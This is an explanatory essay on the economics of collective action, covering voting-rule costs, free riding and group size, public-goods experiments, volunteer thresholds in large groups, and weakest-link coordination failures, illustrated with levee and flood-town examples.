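A group can avoid bargaining with every member by letting some decide for all. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, used two curves to work out how many should have to agree. The first shows the harm that a member expects from decisions made by others. It falls as more people must agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because a member can veto anything that would hurt him. The second shows the time and effort needed to reach a decision. It rises slowly while a proposal's supporters can replace anyone who asks too much, then steeply as they come to need every member. If everyone must agree, each member can hold out for the whole gain and has reason to hide what the deal is worth to him.

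Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers. The table uses invented numbers for the village of ten, and each amount is an expected cost to one household.

| Households that must agree | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching a decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| 6 | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 7 | $300 | $150 | $450 |
| 8 | $200 | $230 | $430 |
| 9 | $100 | $400 | $500 |
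| 10 | $0 | $900 | $900 |

The best rule requires eight of the ten households to agree. Raising the requirement from seven to eight prevents $100 of harm and adds $80 in bargaining costs, but raising it to nine prevents another $100 of harm and adds $170 in bargaining costs. On smooth curves, the sum of harm and bargaining costs is lowest where harm falls exactly as fast as bargaining costs rise. Unanimity here is no better than letting any one household decide for the village, and it would be the best rule only if the tenth household's consent prevented more than $500 of harm.

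Unanimity can be worse than making no collective decisions. If leaving each household to do as it likes costs every household $600, any rule requiring six to nine households to agree is an improvement, but unanimity is not. A simple majority has no special merit either, and Buchanan and Tullock thought 51 per cent hardly preferable to 49. They favoured something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away a person's property, because the potential harm is large. Some American towns allowed a landowner to depart from zoning rules unless 20 per cent of the neighbouring owners objected. Getting consent from 80 per cent is much easier than getting it from everyone, since one stubborn owner cannot block the change alone.

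The argument assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. A minority that expects to lose every vote has good reason to insist on a veto, however much that burdens the others. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis has little relevance to a society with such permanent divisions.

They also thought that purely voluntary agreements resemble decisions under unanimity, because nearly everyone affected must receive enough to consent. That puts Coase's bargains near the high end of the second curve. A government can avoid some of these costs by binding people who disagree, but its costs still grow with its population, since a majority takes 51 people in a community of 100 and 501 in a community of 1,000. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommended organising collective work in the smallest unit that covers everyone it affects. On that principle, a village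 can manage its own levee, but only a worldwide unit would cover everyone who shares the atmosphere.

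## Free riding and group size

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group would have trouble acting together even if organising cost nothing. He held that rational, self-interested people usually won't band together to pursue a common interest unless their group is small or something besides the shared benefit motivates them. Many political thinkers before him had assumed that a common interest was enough.

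Someone who contributes to a shared good pays the whole cost of her contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so she contributes less than the group would want. The larger the group, the smaller her fraction and the less she contributes. Past some size, she would get back too little to justify contributing even one dollar, and the group may get none of the good even though everyone wants it. Olson thought that even unselfish people would hold back, because nobody is impressed by a sacrifice with no visible effect, which he compared to fighting a flood with a pail.

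### When one member pays for everyone

Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its total cost and F one member's share of the value. A member gains by buying the good alone if FV > C, or F > C/V. If a levee costs $10,000 and saves a village $30,000, a household would pay for it alone only if that household received more than a third of the benefit. Ten equal households would each receive a tenth, so none would pay for the levee alone.

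Now suppose that the households suffer unequal shares of any flood damage and that the contractor charges $3,000 for each foot of height. A mill suffers 40 per cent of the damage, a bakery 28 per cent and each of the other eight households 4 per cent. The table shows how much damage each additional foot prevents.

| | First foot | Second foot | Third foot | Fourth foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole village** | $15,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
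| **Mill** | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,000 | $800 |
| **Bakery** | $4,200 | $2,520 | $1,400 | $560 |
| **Each other household** | $600 | $360 | $200 | $80 |

The mill pays for two feet, because each is worth more to it than the $3,000 it costs. The bakery would have paid for one foot if it were alone, but with two already built it pays for nothing. The bakery gains $6,720, while the mill, which had more at stake, gains only $3,600. Olson called this tendency the exploitation of the great by the small. The village's levee is also too low, since a third foot would prevent $5,000 of damage for $3,000 but is worth only $2,000 to the mill.

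Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by supplying some of the good alone, as the mill does here. In an intermediate group, no member would gain by doing this, but the group is small enough for the others to notice if someone stops contributing. They can threaten to stop too, so an intermediate group may get the good if it organises. In a latent group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

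Olson concluded that a latent group will act only if its members are compelled to contribute or if contributors receive a private reward that others do not. Economists call both selective incentives. Governments fund armies through taxes because patriotic donations would not raise enough. A medical association can attract doctors with a journal and legal help, then spend some of their dues on lobbying that benefits every doctor. In this theory, the lobbying is a by-product of selling those services.

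### When extra members cost nothing

As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, but the amount she gains may not. If ten more households move in behind the levee, each household's share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, but the levee still saves each household $3,000. When n members each gain v, F = 1/n and V = nv, so Olson's condition F > C/V becomes v > C. Group size then matters only if it changes each member's benefit or the total cost.

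Oliver and Marwell focused on the cost. They imagined a university department whose members must share any computer terminals they buy. If half the members want to work at any one time, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A terminal costs $500 and supplies a fifth of what the small department needs, so a member would buy one only if full access were worth more than $2,500 to her. In the large department, it would have to be worth more than $25,000. (Oliver and Marwell's own figures are twice as high, which would be right if everyone wanted a terminal at once, but the difference is still tenfold.) Olson is correct in this case because the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it.

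Their other example has a fixed cost. A university computer centre can join BITNET, an early international network, for a single fee, which one user must pay in full from a research grant. Suppose one user in a hundred has both the money and enough interest in the network to do so. The probability that a centre with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent with 10 users, 63 per cent with 100 and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. The largest centre can expect to have ten such people, though each might wait for another to pay.

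Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods he studied had large fixed costs, but he never worked out how they affected his argument. He also recognised that it would be circular to define large groups as those in which no contribution is noticeable. He therefore proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member would gain from them. If so, the obstacle is the high cost of the goods rather than the size of the group.

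Oliver and Marwell also cited evidence that large groups do act. Studies found that the best predictor of American riots in the 1960s was the size of a city's Black population, and that the best predictor of campus protests was the size of the student body. This is weaker support than it may seem, because size could predict protest even if students at big universities free ride just as much as students elsewhere. If the same small proportion of students is ready to protest everywhere, a big university will more often have enough of them to start a demonstration. But the findings do count against a general rule that large groups fail, and they fit Oliver and Marwell's view that most collective action comes from a small, committed minority.

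### A thousand against one

Groups often have to compete with each other. The economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined a tariff that costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs. He expected it to pass because that person would work hard for it and the others would hardly resist. Esteban and Ray (2001) showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that the outcome depends on how quickly effort gets harder as a person does more of it.

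In their model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each person chooses how much effort to make while taking everyone else's as given. The table applies their equations to Pareto's example. It shows the chance that the thousand defeat the tariff, first when they have a thousand francs at stake between them and then when each has as much at stake as the person who wants the tariff.

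| How the cost of effort rises | 1 franc each | 1,000 francs each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 0.1% | 50% |
| With the square of effort | 50% | 97% |
| With the cube of effort | 91% | 99% |

When the cost of effort rises with its square, an opponent of the tariff with a thousandth as much at stake as its single supporter makes a thousandth as much effort, so a thousand such opponents match the supporter. If the cost rises faster than that, further effort soon becomes too costly for the supporter, while each opponent contributes a little at low cost. Larger groups then win more often, even if they have to divide the prize. Each member still does less than a member of a smaller group would, and also ends up with less if the prize is divided.

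Esteban and Ray think costs usually rise in this way when people contribute time, since there are only 24 hours in a day. Rich groups can contribute money instead, and their marginal cost may hardly rise. That might explain why lobbies for tariffs and tax cuts tend to be narrow, while campaigns for welfare programmes tend to be broad. In the model, however, the first moment of effort costs nothing, so even a person with one franc at stake does something. If the least she can do is write a letter that takes ten minutes, she probably won't bother, and Pareto's prediction holds. Small fixed costs could also undermine Dixit and Olson's voluntary meetings.

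### Experiments with up to a hundred people

Economists usually study free riding with a game in which each of n players receives some money every round and decides how much to put in a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays each player r dollars, whether or not that player contributed. If r is below 1, a selfish player gives nothing, because each dollar given returns less than a dollar to the giver. If nr is above 1, everyone does better when all give everything than when nobody gives.

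*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. Players gave more when the return was higher, and larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, there was no clear difference between the two sizes.

To test groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. With a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, size made no discernible difference. Groups of 40 with a return of only 0.03 gave much less, and their giving fell quickly.

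Most of the students played for extra marks instead of cash. They could earn up to three marks, depending on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest possible. Because the highest possible earnings were far greater in a large group, giving tokens away lowered a student's mark by less there. At a return of 0.30, a student in a group of 4 who gave every token in every round lost about 1.3 marks relative to keeping everything, but a student in a group of 100 lost only 0.07. Isaac and colleagues also ran three sessions of 40 people for cash at this return, and those groups gave even more than the ones playing for marks. This suggests that the marking scheme is not the whole explanation, although three sessions provide limited evidence.

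In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) paid everyone in cash and used returns as low as 0.02. They linked laboratories in four German cities so that up to a hundred people could play together, and a live video feed showed players that the others were real. Each player received €1.20 a round for ten rounds. Each condition had eight groups, and 5,160 people took part in the whole project. The table shows ten of the thirteen linked-laboratory conditions.

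| Group size (n) | Return to each member from €1 (r) | Total return to the group (nr) | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €0.06 | €1.20 | 12.0% |
| 30 | €0.04 | €1.20 | 10.3% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 11.1% |
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 26.9% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 13.4% |
| 40 | €0.06 | €2.40 | 19.0% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 20.2% |
| 30 | €0.12 | €3.60 | 25.6% |
| 60 | €0.06 | €3.60 | 26.0% |
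| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 22.8% |

Among groups of 20 or more, size hardly mattered when each euro contributed produced the same total return for the group. When the return to each member was the same, larger groups gave slightly more. At a return of €0.02 per member, groups of 100 gave 13.4 per cent and groups of 60 gave 11.1 per cent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because each euro also produced a larger total return in the larger group. Doubling the return per member to €0.04 had a much stronger effect than adding forty people.

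The two conditions with a total return of €2.00 come closest to Olson's argument, because each euro contributed produces the same total in both but is divided among more people in the larger group. Members of the groups of 100 gave 13.4 per cent of their money, about half the 26.9 per cent given by members of the groups of 8. A group of 100 still contributed about six times as much in total as a group of 8.

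Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with very small returns to provide almost nothing. Average contributions over ten rounds support this, but those in the last round support it less. In that round, groups of 100 with a return of €0.02 gave 3.7 per cent, while groups of 8 gave 12.6 per cent. A return of two cents on the euro is also far larger than what one person in a country of millions gets back from her own contribution to clean air.

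They suggest that people cooperate more when the benefit of cooperating is obvious. They measure how obvious it is by r − 1/n, the return minus the return at which giving would break even for the group. This measure is 0.125 for the groups of 8, and 0.01 for both the groups of 20 and the groups of 100 with a return of €0.02. The groups of 20 gave almost the same share as those groups of 100. In most of their statistical comparisons, a version in which the effect levels off predicted giving better than the alternatives. However, they thought of the measure after seeing the first five conditions and included those conditions in the test. The formula may well describe giving in these games without showing what the players found obvious.

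Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with a return to each member of 0.3 euros for every euro given. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by only 10 per cent, although each euro given then produced ten times as much for the group. Efficiency rose because contributors gave more, not because more people contributed. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, studied still smaller groups and found that adding members increased giving when the return was 0.3 but made no significant difference when it was 0.75.

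All these games leave out what Olson thought gave small groups their advantage. Every player's return is below 1, so none would gain by paying alone, as the mill would. The players were generally anonymous, so a group of four could not watch or shame its members as four neighbours would, and nobody could fine free riders. The experiments therefore test Olson's pessimism about large groups better than his optimism about small ones.

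### Forests and villages

*Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that protect community forests and where neighbours can watch each other. The medium-sized villages organised monitoring much more successfully than the small or large ones. This may be because a guard costs about the same however many households share the wages, so small villages struggle to pay, while free riding is harder to control in large ones. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) developed a model with a similar pattern, in which group members deal with each other repeatedly but are sometimes unable to contribute. Adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate while the group is small and weakens it once the group is large. Twenty-one villages are too few to establish a best size, which would probably depend on the shared good.

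Groups with the same size and returns can also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Every group had five members from the same village, who did not know which of their neighbours they were playing with. Each member received 12 lempiras a round. The experimenters doubled the contributions to the pot and divided the total equally, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 lempiras to every member. Because the group size never changed, the study cannot test whether size matters.

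Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6 over ten rounds, a much smaller decline than in the German laboratories. The difference may have nothing to do with village life, because the return was higher than in any of the German games and the villagers did not know when the game would end. After the third round, most players settled into giving either a lot or a little, and few switched later. High giving was likely to last if about 60 per cent of players gave more than average in the early rounds.

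Those early contributors may have been generous people who would have kept giving anyway. Papamichalis and colleagues tried to separate other players' influence from each person's own habits, and estimated that when the others gave one lempira more in one round, a person gave nearly one more in the next. People with more friends in the village also gave more, so Papamichalis and colleagues suggested recruiting well-connected villagers first. They did not test this by choosing who would start, and popular people may be more generous for reasons their neighbours would not copy.

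## How many volunteers a large group can raise

In those experiments, every euro or lempira a player gave produced something, however little the others gave. But a levee is useless unless a minimum number of people work on it. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) works out how often large groups reach such a threshold when nobody knows how burdensome taking part would be for anyone else.

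In their game, a group succeeds if at least m of its n members act, and success is worth v to every member. Each member's cost of acting, c, is drawn at random from the same known distribution, and only that member learns their own cost. All members decide at the same time, and those who act lose c even if too few others act. Costs can be greater than v, and a member with such a cost would refuse to act even if they were sure that success depended on them.

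As in the levee village, a member acts only if c is at most v times the chance of being pivotal, which is the chance that exactly m − 1 of the others act. That chance depends on how many others are willing to act, and they are making the same calculation. The result is a cut-off cost below which members act and above which they do not. The cut-off equals v times the chance of being pivotal when everyone follows this rule. If m is greater than one, a cut-off of zero always satisfies this condition, because nobody has a reason to act alone. Battaglini and Palfrey look for the highest cut-off that does, so their results describe the best a group can hope for.

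### When one volunteer is enough

Economists call the case m = 1 the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose somebody in a riverside town must go out in a storm to close a sluice gate. Closing it will save every resident $800. The trip would cost a resident anything from $0 to $1,000, depending on age, health and distance from the gate, and every amount in that range is equally likely. A resident is pivotal only if nobody else goes.

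| Residents | Cost below which a resident goes | Chance that somebody goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $444 | 69% |
| 10 | $162 | 83% |
| 100 | $32 | 96% |
| 1,000 | $5 | 99.4% |

Each resident becomes much less willing to go as the town grows, but a larger town is more likely to include someone who lives next to the gate. Whether the chance of success rises with group size depends on the distribution of costs, but Battaglini and Palfrey show in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that the average member's expected gain always rises.

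The result depends on differences between people. If the trip costs everybody exactly $400, no resident has more reason to go than another, and each goes with the same probability. A resident is undecided only if the chance that nobody else goes is one half, since half of $800 is $400. This holds in a town of any size, so adding residents makes each of them less likely to go. The chance that somebody closes the gate is 75 per cent with two residents and 54 per cent with ten, and it falls towards 50 per cent as the town grows.

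### Where the two-thirds comes from

Now suppose the town has 1,000 residents and needs 100 of them to stack sandbags all night, with the same range of costs and the same $800 benefit. One resident in ten has a cost below $100, so the cut-off must be about $100 for enough people to volunteer.

Residents will not accept a cut-off that high. When about 100 people are expected, the actual number will often be off by ten or so, because random variation in a count is roughly its square root. The chance that exactly 99 others come is therefore only about 4 per cent. Four per cent of $800 is about $32, and only thirty-odd residents have costs that low. But if only thirty-odd people are expected, the chance that exactly 99 others come is practically zero, so those residents stay home too.

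The same reasoning gives a general limit. To have a good chance, the group needs a share m/n of its members to be willing. The chance of being pivotal is at most about 0.4/√m when m is a small part of n. If costs range evenly from 0 to 1, the share of members who are willing is therefore at most about 0.4v/√m. The group needs

m/n ≤ 0.4v/√m, or m ≤ (0.4vn)^(2/3)

Battaglini and Palfrey proved that if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), the chance of success approaches one as the group grows, even without an organiser. If m grows faster than n^(2/3), nobody acts once the group passes a certain size. The proof holds for any v below the highest cost and for almost any distribution of costs, as long as some members have costs close to zero.

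For a group of 1,000, n^(2/3) is 100, and for a group of a million it is 10,000. These figures are not cut-offs for any actual group, because the theorem concerns only growth rates and would be the same if every group needed ten times as many people. In the riverside town, the limit is 48 volunteers out of 1,000 residents. With a million residents it would be roughly 4,700, or about a hundred times as many volunteers from a thousand times as many people. The limit would be higher if more residents had very low costs.

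The chance of success drops suddenly to zero once the town needs more volunteers than its limit. A town of 1,000 that needs 48 volunteers gets them about half the time, but if it needs 49, nobody volunteers.

### Lots, volunteers and drafts

How much an organiser can help depends on whether members may refuse. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three helpers out of ten members. Suppose the event is worth $50 to each member, and helping for an afternoon costs a member anything up to $100. The organiser could draw three names at random. Before the draw, even a member whose cost is $100 should favour this, because a three-in-ten chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $30, which is less than the $50 the event is worth.

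After the draw, that member would refuse. If costs range evenly from $0 to $100, half the people drawn would lose by helping, even if the other two were certain to turn up. If each person accepts with probability q, both of the others accept with probability q², so helping is worthwhile only if it costs less than $50 × q². The probability that a person's cost is that low is 0.5q², so q = 0.5q². The only probability that satisfies this equation is zero, so the lottery fails completely, even though everyone was in favour of it before the draw.

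The organiser does better by asking for volunteers first. If fewer than three come forward, she cancels the event and nobody wastes an afternoon. If more than three do, she draws three names from the volunteers. Those three then know that exactly two others are coming and that the event depends on each of them, so none of them has a reason to back out. Battaglini and Palfrey call this a volunteer-based organisation.

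Some people who are willing to help won't volunteer, because they hope others will. With evenly distributed costs, members volunteer if helping would cost them less than about $26. For someone at that cut-off, volunteering raises the chance of the event by 30 percentage points, which is worth $15, but it also brings a 58 per cent chance of having to help, which has an expected cost of $15. The event takes place about half the time, compared with never if there were no organiser and always if the organiser could compel people to help.

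The next table applies the same equations to the town of 1,000. The draft chooses residents by lot, and they cannot refuse. The highest possible bill is the total if every worker had the highest cost, $1,000.

| People needed | Highest possible bill | Success with no organiser | Success with volunteers | Success with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20,000 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 40 | $40,000 | 70% | 81% | 100% |
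| 50 | $50,000 | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| 100 | $100,000 | 0% | 30% | 100% |

Protection from the flood is worth $800,000 to the town, sixteen times the most that fifty workers could cost. Yet nobody turns up without an organiser. The product rule does not predict this, even after comparing the total cost with the total benefit. That comparison does apply to the draft, which every resident would accept in advance whenever the highest possible bill is less than the total benefit. A voluntary effort also needs enough people whose costs are below a small fraction of what they stand to gain.

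The total cost is also a poor guide to how many people could share the work. In a city of a million, with the same costs and benefits per person, 100 volunteers would almost certainly come forward without an organiser.

### How far an organiser can take a large group

Asking for volunteers improves the odds in every group, but it does not change the two-thirds limit. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that if m grows faster than n^(2/3), the chance of success with an organiser also approaches zero. The same is true of every other scheme that relies only on communication. In very large groups, no such scheme does noticeably better than asking for volunteers with an organiser who can require more of them than the task needs before going ahead. Requiring extra volunteers wastes some chances to succeed, but it could make people more willing to volunteer.

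The decline is much slower with an organiser, however. In one simulation, v was 0.8 of the highest cost and m was 0.2 times n^0.85, which is about 70 people in a group of 1,000 and 500 in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more always failed without an organiser, but groups of more than 10,000 that had one still had a chance of success above 20 per cent.

Organised groups do worse if they need a fixed share of their members to act. Battaglini and Palfrey (2023), in an earlier version of *Organizing for Collective Action*, simulated groups that needed a fifth of their members. Unorganised groups failed once they had 30 members. Organised groups relying on volunteers had reported success rates of 31 per cent with 100 members and 4 per cent with 500. These figures seem to leave out cases where exactly enough people volunteer, which the model also counts as successes. Including them raises the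 rates to about 40 and 5 per cent.

Volunteers also need someone to organise them. Battaglini and Palfrey suppose that a group organises only if the expected gain per member exceeds the cost per member of doing so. In a very large group, organising adds almost nothing to the chance of success, so nobody does it and even that small gain is lost. They therefore expect small groups to organise and often succeed, and large groups to stay unorganised and seldom succeed. They conclude that voluntary action is not enough in societies of tens of millions and that a government must be able to compel people, unless the number of volunteers required grows slowly enough with group size that no organisation is necessary.

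These results are about calculating, self-interested people and have had little direct testing. In several laboratory experiments, players who could talk before contributing came up with arrangements similar to the volunteer-based organisation. That is encouraging, but most of those experiments had only a few players, or players who knew each other's costs, so they cannot show whether success would fall in large groups as the theory predicts.

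### When members can pay each other

The organiser in this game has no money to offer. Even with side payments, there would be the problem that only the members know how much they care. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member alone knows what the proposal is worth to her, and that value may be negative. They proved that under very mild conditions, if these values are independent, the chance that the group accepts an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples this happens even though everyone knows that accepting would be efficient.

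Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the result with a town that wants to pay a factory to pollute less. Under any reasonably efficient scheme, the residents who suffer most must pay more. A resident who understates her suffering pays less, but increases the risk that the town will not raise enough to pay the factory. The amount she saves does not depend on the town's size, but the risk that her understatement will prevent the deal shrinks as the town grows. In a large enough town, all the residents understate their suffering and the factory continues to pollute.

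If residents instead have the right to clean air, the factory must compensate every one of them, so they exaggerate how much they would suffer. In a large town, the factory then cannot afford to open even when its profits would more than cover the real harm. Coase argued that if bargaining were free, the law would determine only who pays, but in Neeman's model it also determines whether people can reach an efficient agreement.

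Neeman proposes dividing the right, so that the factory may pollute up to some intermediate level and any resident may insist that it go no further. Residents might then either pay for less pollution or be paid to accept more. This gives them reasons both to overstate and to understate their suffering, and at a suitable level the two can balance. Which levels work depends on residents' preferences and the factory's profits, but if any level works, a range of levels usually does, so lawmakers need not find an exact one. If none works, an arbitrator with the power to bind people can still reach the efficient result, and Neeman shows that this requires only slight compulsion if the rights are well chosen.

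The draft always works in the town of 1,000, and Battaglini and Palfrey explain why this does not contradict Mailath and Postlewaite. The earlier theorem assumes, in effect, that the total benefit would be less than the total cost if every member had the highest possible cost. When the benefit would cover even that total, an organiser can draw lots without asking anyone about their costs, so nobody has an opportunity to lie. The organiser must still be able to enforce the result.

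### If people were more alike, or kinder

Some of the optimism about small thresholds comes from assuming that a large group contains many people with very low costs. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, removed that assumption by giving every member the same known cost. They fixed the number of volunteers needed at more than one and looked for the best outcome in which all members behave alike. Under these conditions, the chance of success always falls as the group grows. If six people must act and acting costs each of them a fifth of the benefit, a group of 7 succeeds 97 per cent of the time, a group of 22 succeeds 47 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in a group of 23.

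The chance of success need not fall to zero if the cost is low enough. With the same threshold of six and a cost of a tenth of the benefit, it never drops below about 79 per cent, however large the group. Nöldeke and Peña found a similar decline when contributors get their money back after a failure, at least when costs are low. They see this as confirming Olson's claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, where costs are private and the threshold is fixed, groups become almost certain to succeed as they grow. Members of real groups differ in their costs, which favours this model, but a group of similar firms or farmers may be closer to the models in which success becomes less likely.

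Self-interest can also bring in volunteers. If 1 per cent of a town's residents enjoy stacking sandbags with others, they will come whether or not their help decides the outcome. As long as the number of workers needed grows more slowly than the population, a large enough town will have enough workers, even without an organiser. But if the town always needs 5 per cent of its residents, that 1 per cent will not be enough, and the theory's pessimistic result still holds.

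All these models also assume that people with the same cost behave in the same way. A town with a rota of fifty residents known to have costs below $800 needs neither luck nor compulsion, because each person on the list is pivotal. Battaglini and Palfrey exclude such arrangements from their unorganised groups because somebody would have to draw up the list. They also assume that everyone knows how many people the task requires. Otherwise, nobody could be sure of being pivotal.

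More time may not help a large group raise volunteers. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let members decide over time whether to take part. They found that, in the limit of large groups, a group succeeds either immediately or never, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that delays make no difference in that limit.

Splitting the work into smaller tasks is more promising. Suppose the town replaces 50 all-night shifts with 100 half-night shifts. The highest possible total cost is still $50,000, but no shift costs anyone more than $500. Since this is less than the $800 benefit, an organiser can draw 100 names from the whole town, and everyone drawn will choose to come because each knows the effort would fail without them. The town no longer needs a draft. This works only if the task can be divided without much loss. Half-shifts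 are less useful if it takes most of the night to reach the river or learn the job.

Raising the benefit above the highest cost has the same effect. If each resident stood to lose $1,200 in the flood, nobody would refuse an all-night shift that decided the outcome, and the organiser could fill the 100 places by lot. Without an organiser, the town would still flood, because the residents would have no way to decide which 100 should go.

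## Failure among people who want the same outcome

In a weakest-link problem, everyone must act, so it is easy to decide who should, and nobody can free ride. Groups facing such problems still fail, and large ones fail very often.

### One doubt in a hundred

Suppose all n members must act, and each believes that every other member will act with probability p, independently of the rest. All n − 1 others then act with probability pⁿ⁻¹, so taking part pays only if

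pⁿ⁻¹ > c/v

If p is 0.99, the others all act 91 per cent of the time in a group of 10, but only 0.7 per cent of the time in a group of 500. In the larger group, taking part is worthwhile only for someone who would gain at least about 150 times what she gives up. The table shows the largest group in which taking part is worthwhile.

| Cost as a share of benefit (c/v) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
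|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 138 | 1,386 |
| 1/8 | 20 | 207 | 2,079 |
| 1/16 | 27 | 276 | 2,772 |

Here, when p is 0.99, each halving of the cost per participant lets the group grow by about 69 people, whatever its size, whereas the product rule would let it double. Reducing doubt about whether each member will take part has a much bigger effect. If each is ten times less likely to stay home, the group can be about ten times as large. An organiser of a large weakest-link effort may therefore get more from spending on reassurance than on subsidies.

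The formula is too pessimistic if members' reasons for staying home are connected. If only a closed bridge could keep anyone away, and the chance of a closure is 1 per cent, the others all come 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the group. But the formula can also be too optimistic, because p depends on what members expect of each other. Once they see that pⁿ⁻¹ is below c/v, the 99 per cent who would have come have good reason to stay home too.

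### Seven levels of effort

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game in which each player chooses a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the lowest choice in the group determines how much everyone's effort is worth. In a version that Weber (2006) used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player receives 20 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the group's lowest choice, minus 10 cents for each level of her own. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by choosing less than the others, because dropping one level below them saves a player 10 cents but loses her 20.

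Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs were 40 cents higher throughout. In all seven of their sessions, which had 14 to 16 players each, the lowest choice was 1 from the fourth round onwards. Twelve of their 14 fixed pairs reached 7. Weber combined these results with later studies to show the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
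|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

An extra level of effort is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others go at least as high is above one half. In a pair, each player needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of the other. In a group of 15, each needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14. Initial caution also does more damage in a larger group. If each player has a 10 per cent chance of starting low, 81 per cent of pairs contain no cautious player, but only 21 per cent of groups of 15 do. The others see the low number and reduce their effort in the next round. Groups that reached the lowest level did not recover. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) likewise traced the pattern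 to players' uncertainty about what others would do.

When effort costs less, players have less reason to be cautious. If each level cost 1 cent instead of 10, a player in a group of 15 would need to be only about 81 per cent sure that each of the others would choose a higher level before doing the same. Players in coordination experiments respond strongly to how risky the better choice is, and Weber cites studies in which different incentives improved results in groups of seven or eight. Communication is less reliable than changing incentives. By Weber's account, messages helped small groups, but large groups that could communicate still found coordination difficult.

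### Starting with two

Firms and communities much larger than 15 people do coordinate. Weber suggested that this might be because most of them start small. He tested this by assembling 12 students for each session but letting only two of them play at first. The others joined slowly, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In three more, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the earlier results. Five control groups had 12 players from the beginning.

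The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five control groups. In all three sessions with uninformed newcomers, it fell to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew to 12 members and for at least two rounds at that size. One more held at 5 and another at 3, each for at least two rounds. The other four ended at 1, three of them by the time the twelfth member joined.

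Slow growth can work, but it failed nearly half the time, and the number of sessions is small. When Weber counted each session as a single observation, the advantage over the control groups was only weakly significant. In one group, the lowest choice fell by one level as new members joined, and players came to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let a manager decide when to add players. All four managers first expanded too fast, but two started again more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

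Growth does not help a group that is already large and failing to coordinate. Letting people choose their partners may help more. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players in a weakest-link game could leave their groups, and groups could merge. Players had a reason to merge because larger groups could earn more. In most communities, large groups that coordinated well came to dominate. Small founding groups set a norm of making full effort and not panicking when someone slipped, and doubters eventually adopted it. However, a village cannot easily replace a household that lives on the weakest stretch of the river.

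### The electronic mail game

Weber's newcomers needed to know the group's history, and the existing members needed to know that the newcomers knew it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how hard it can be to establish this kind of mutual certainty through private messages.

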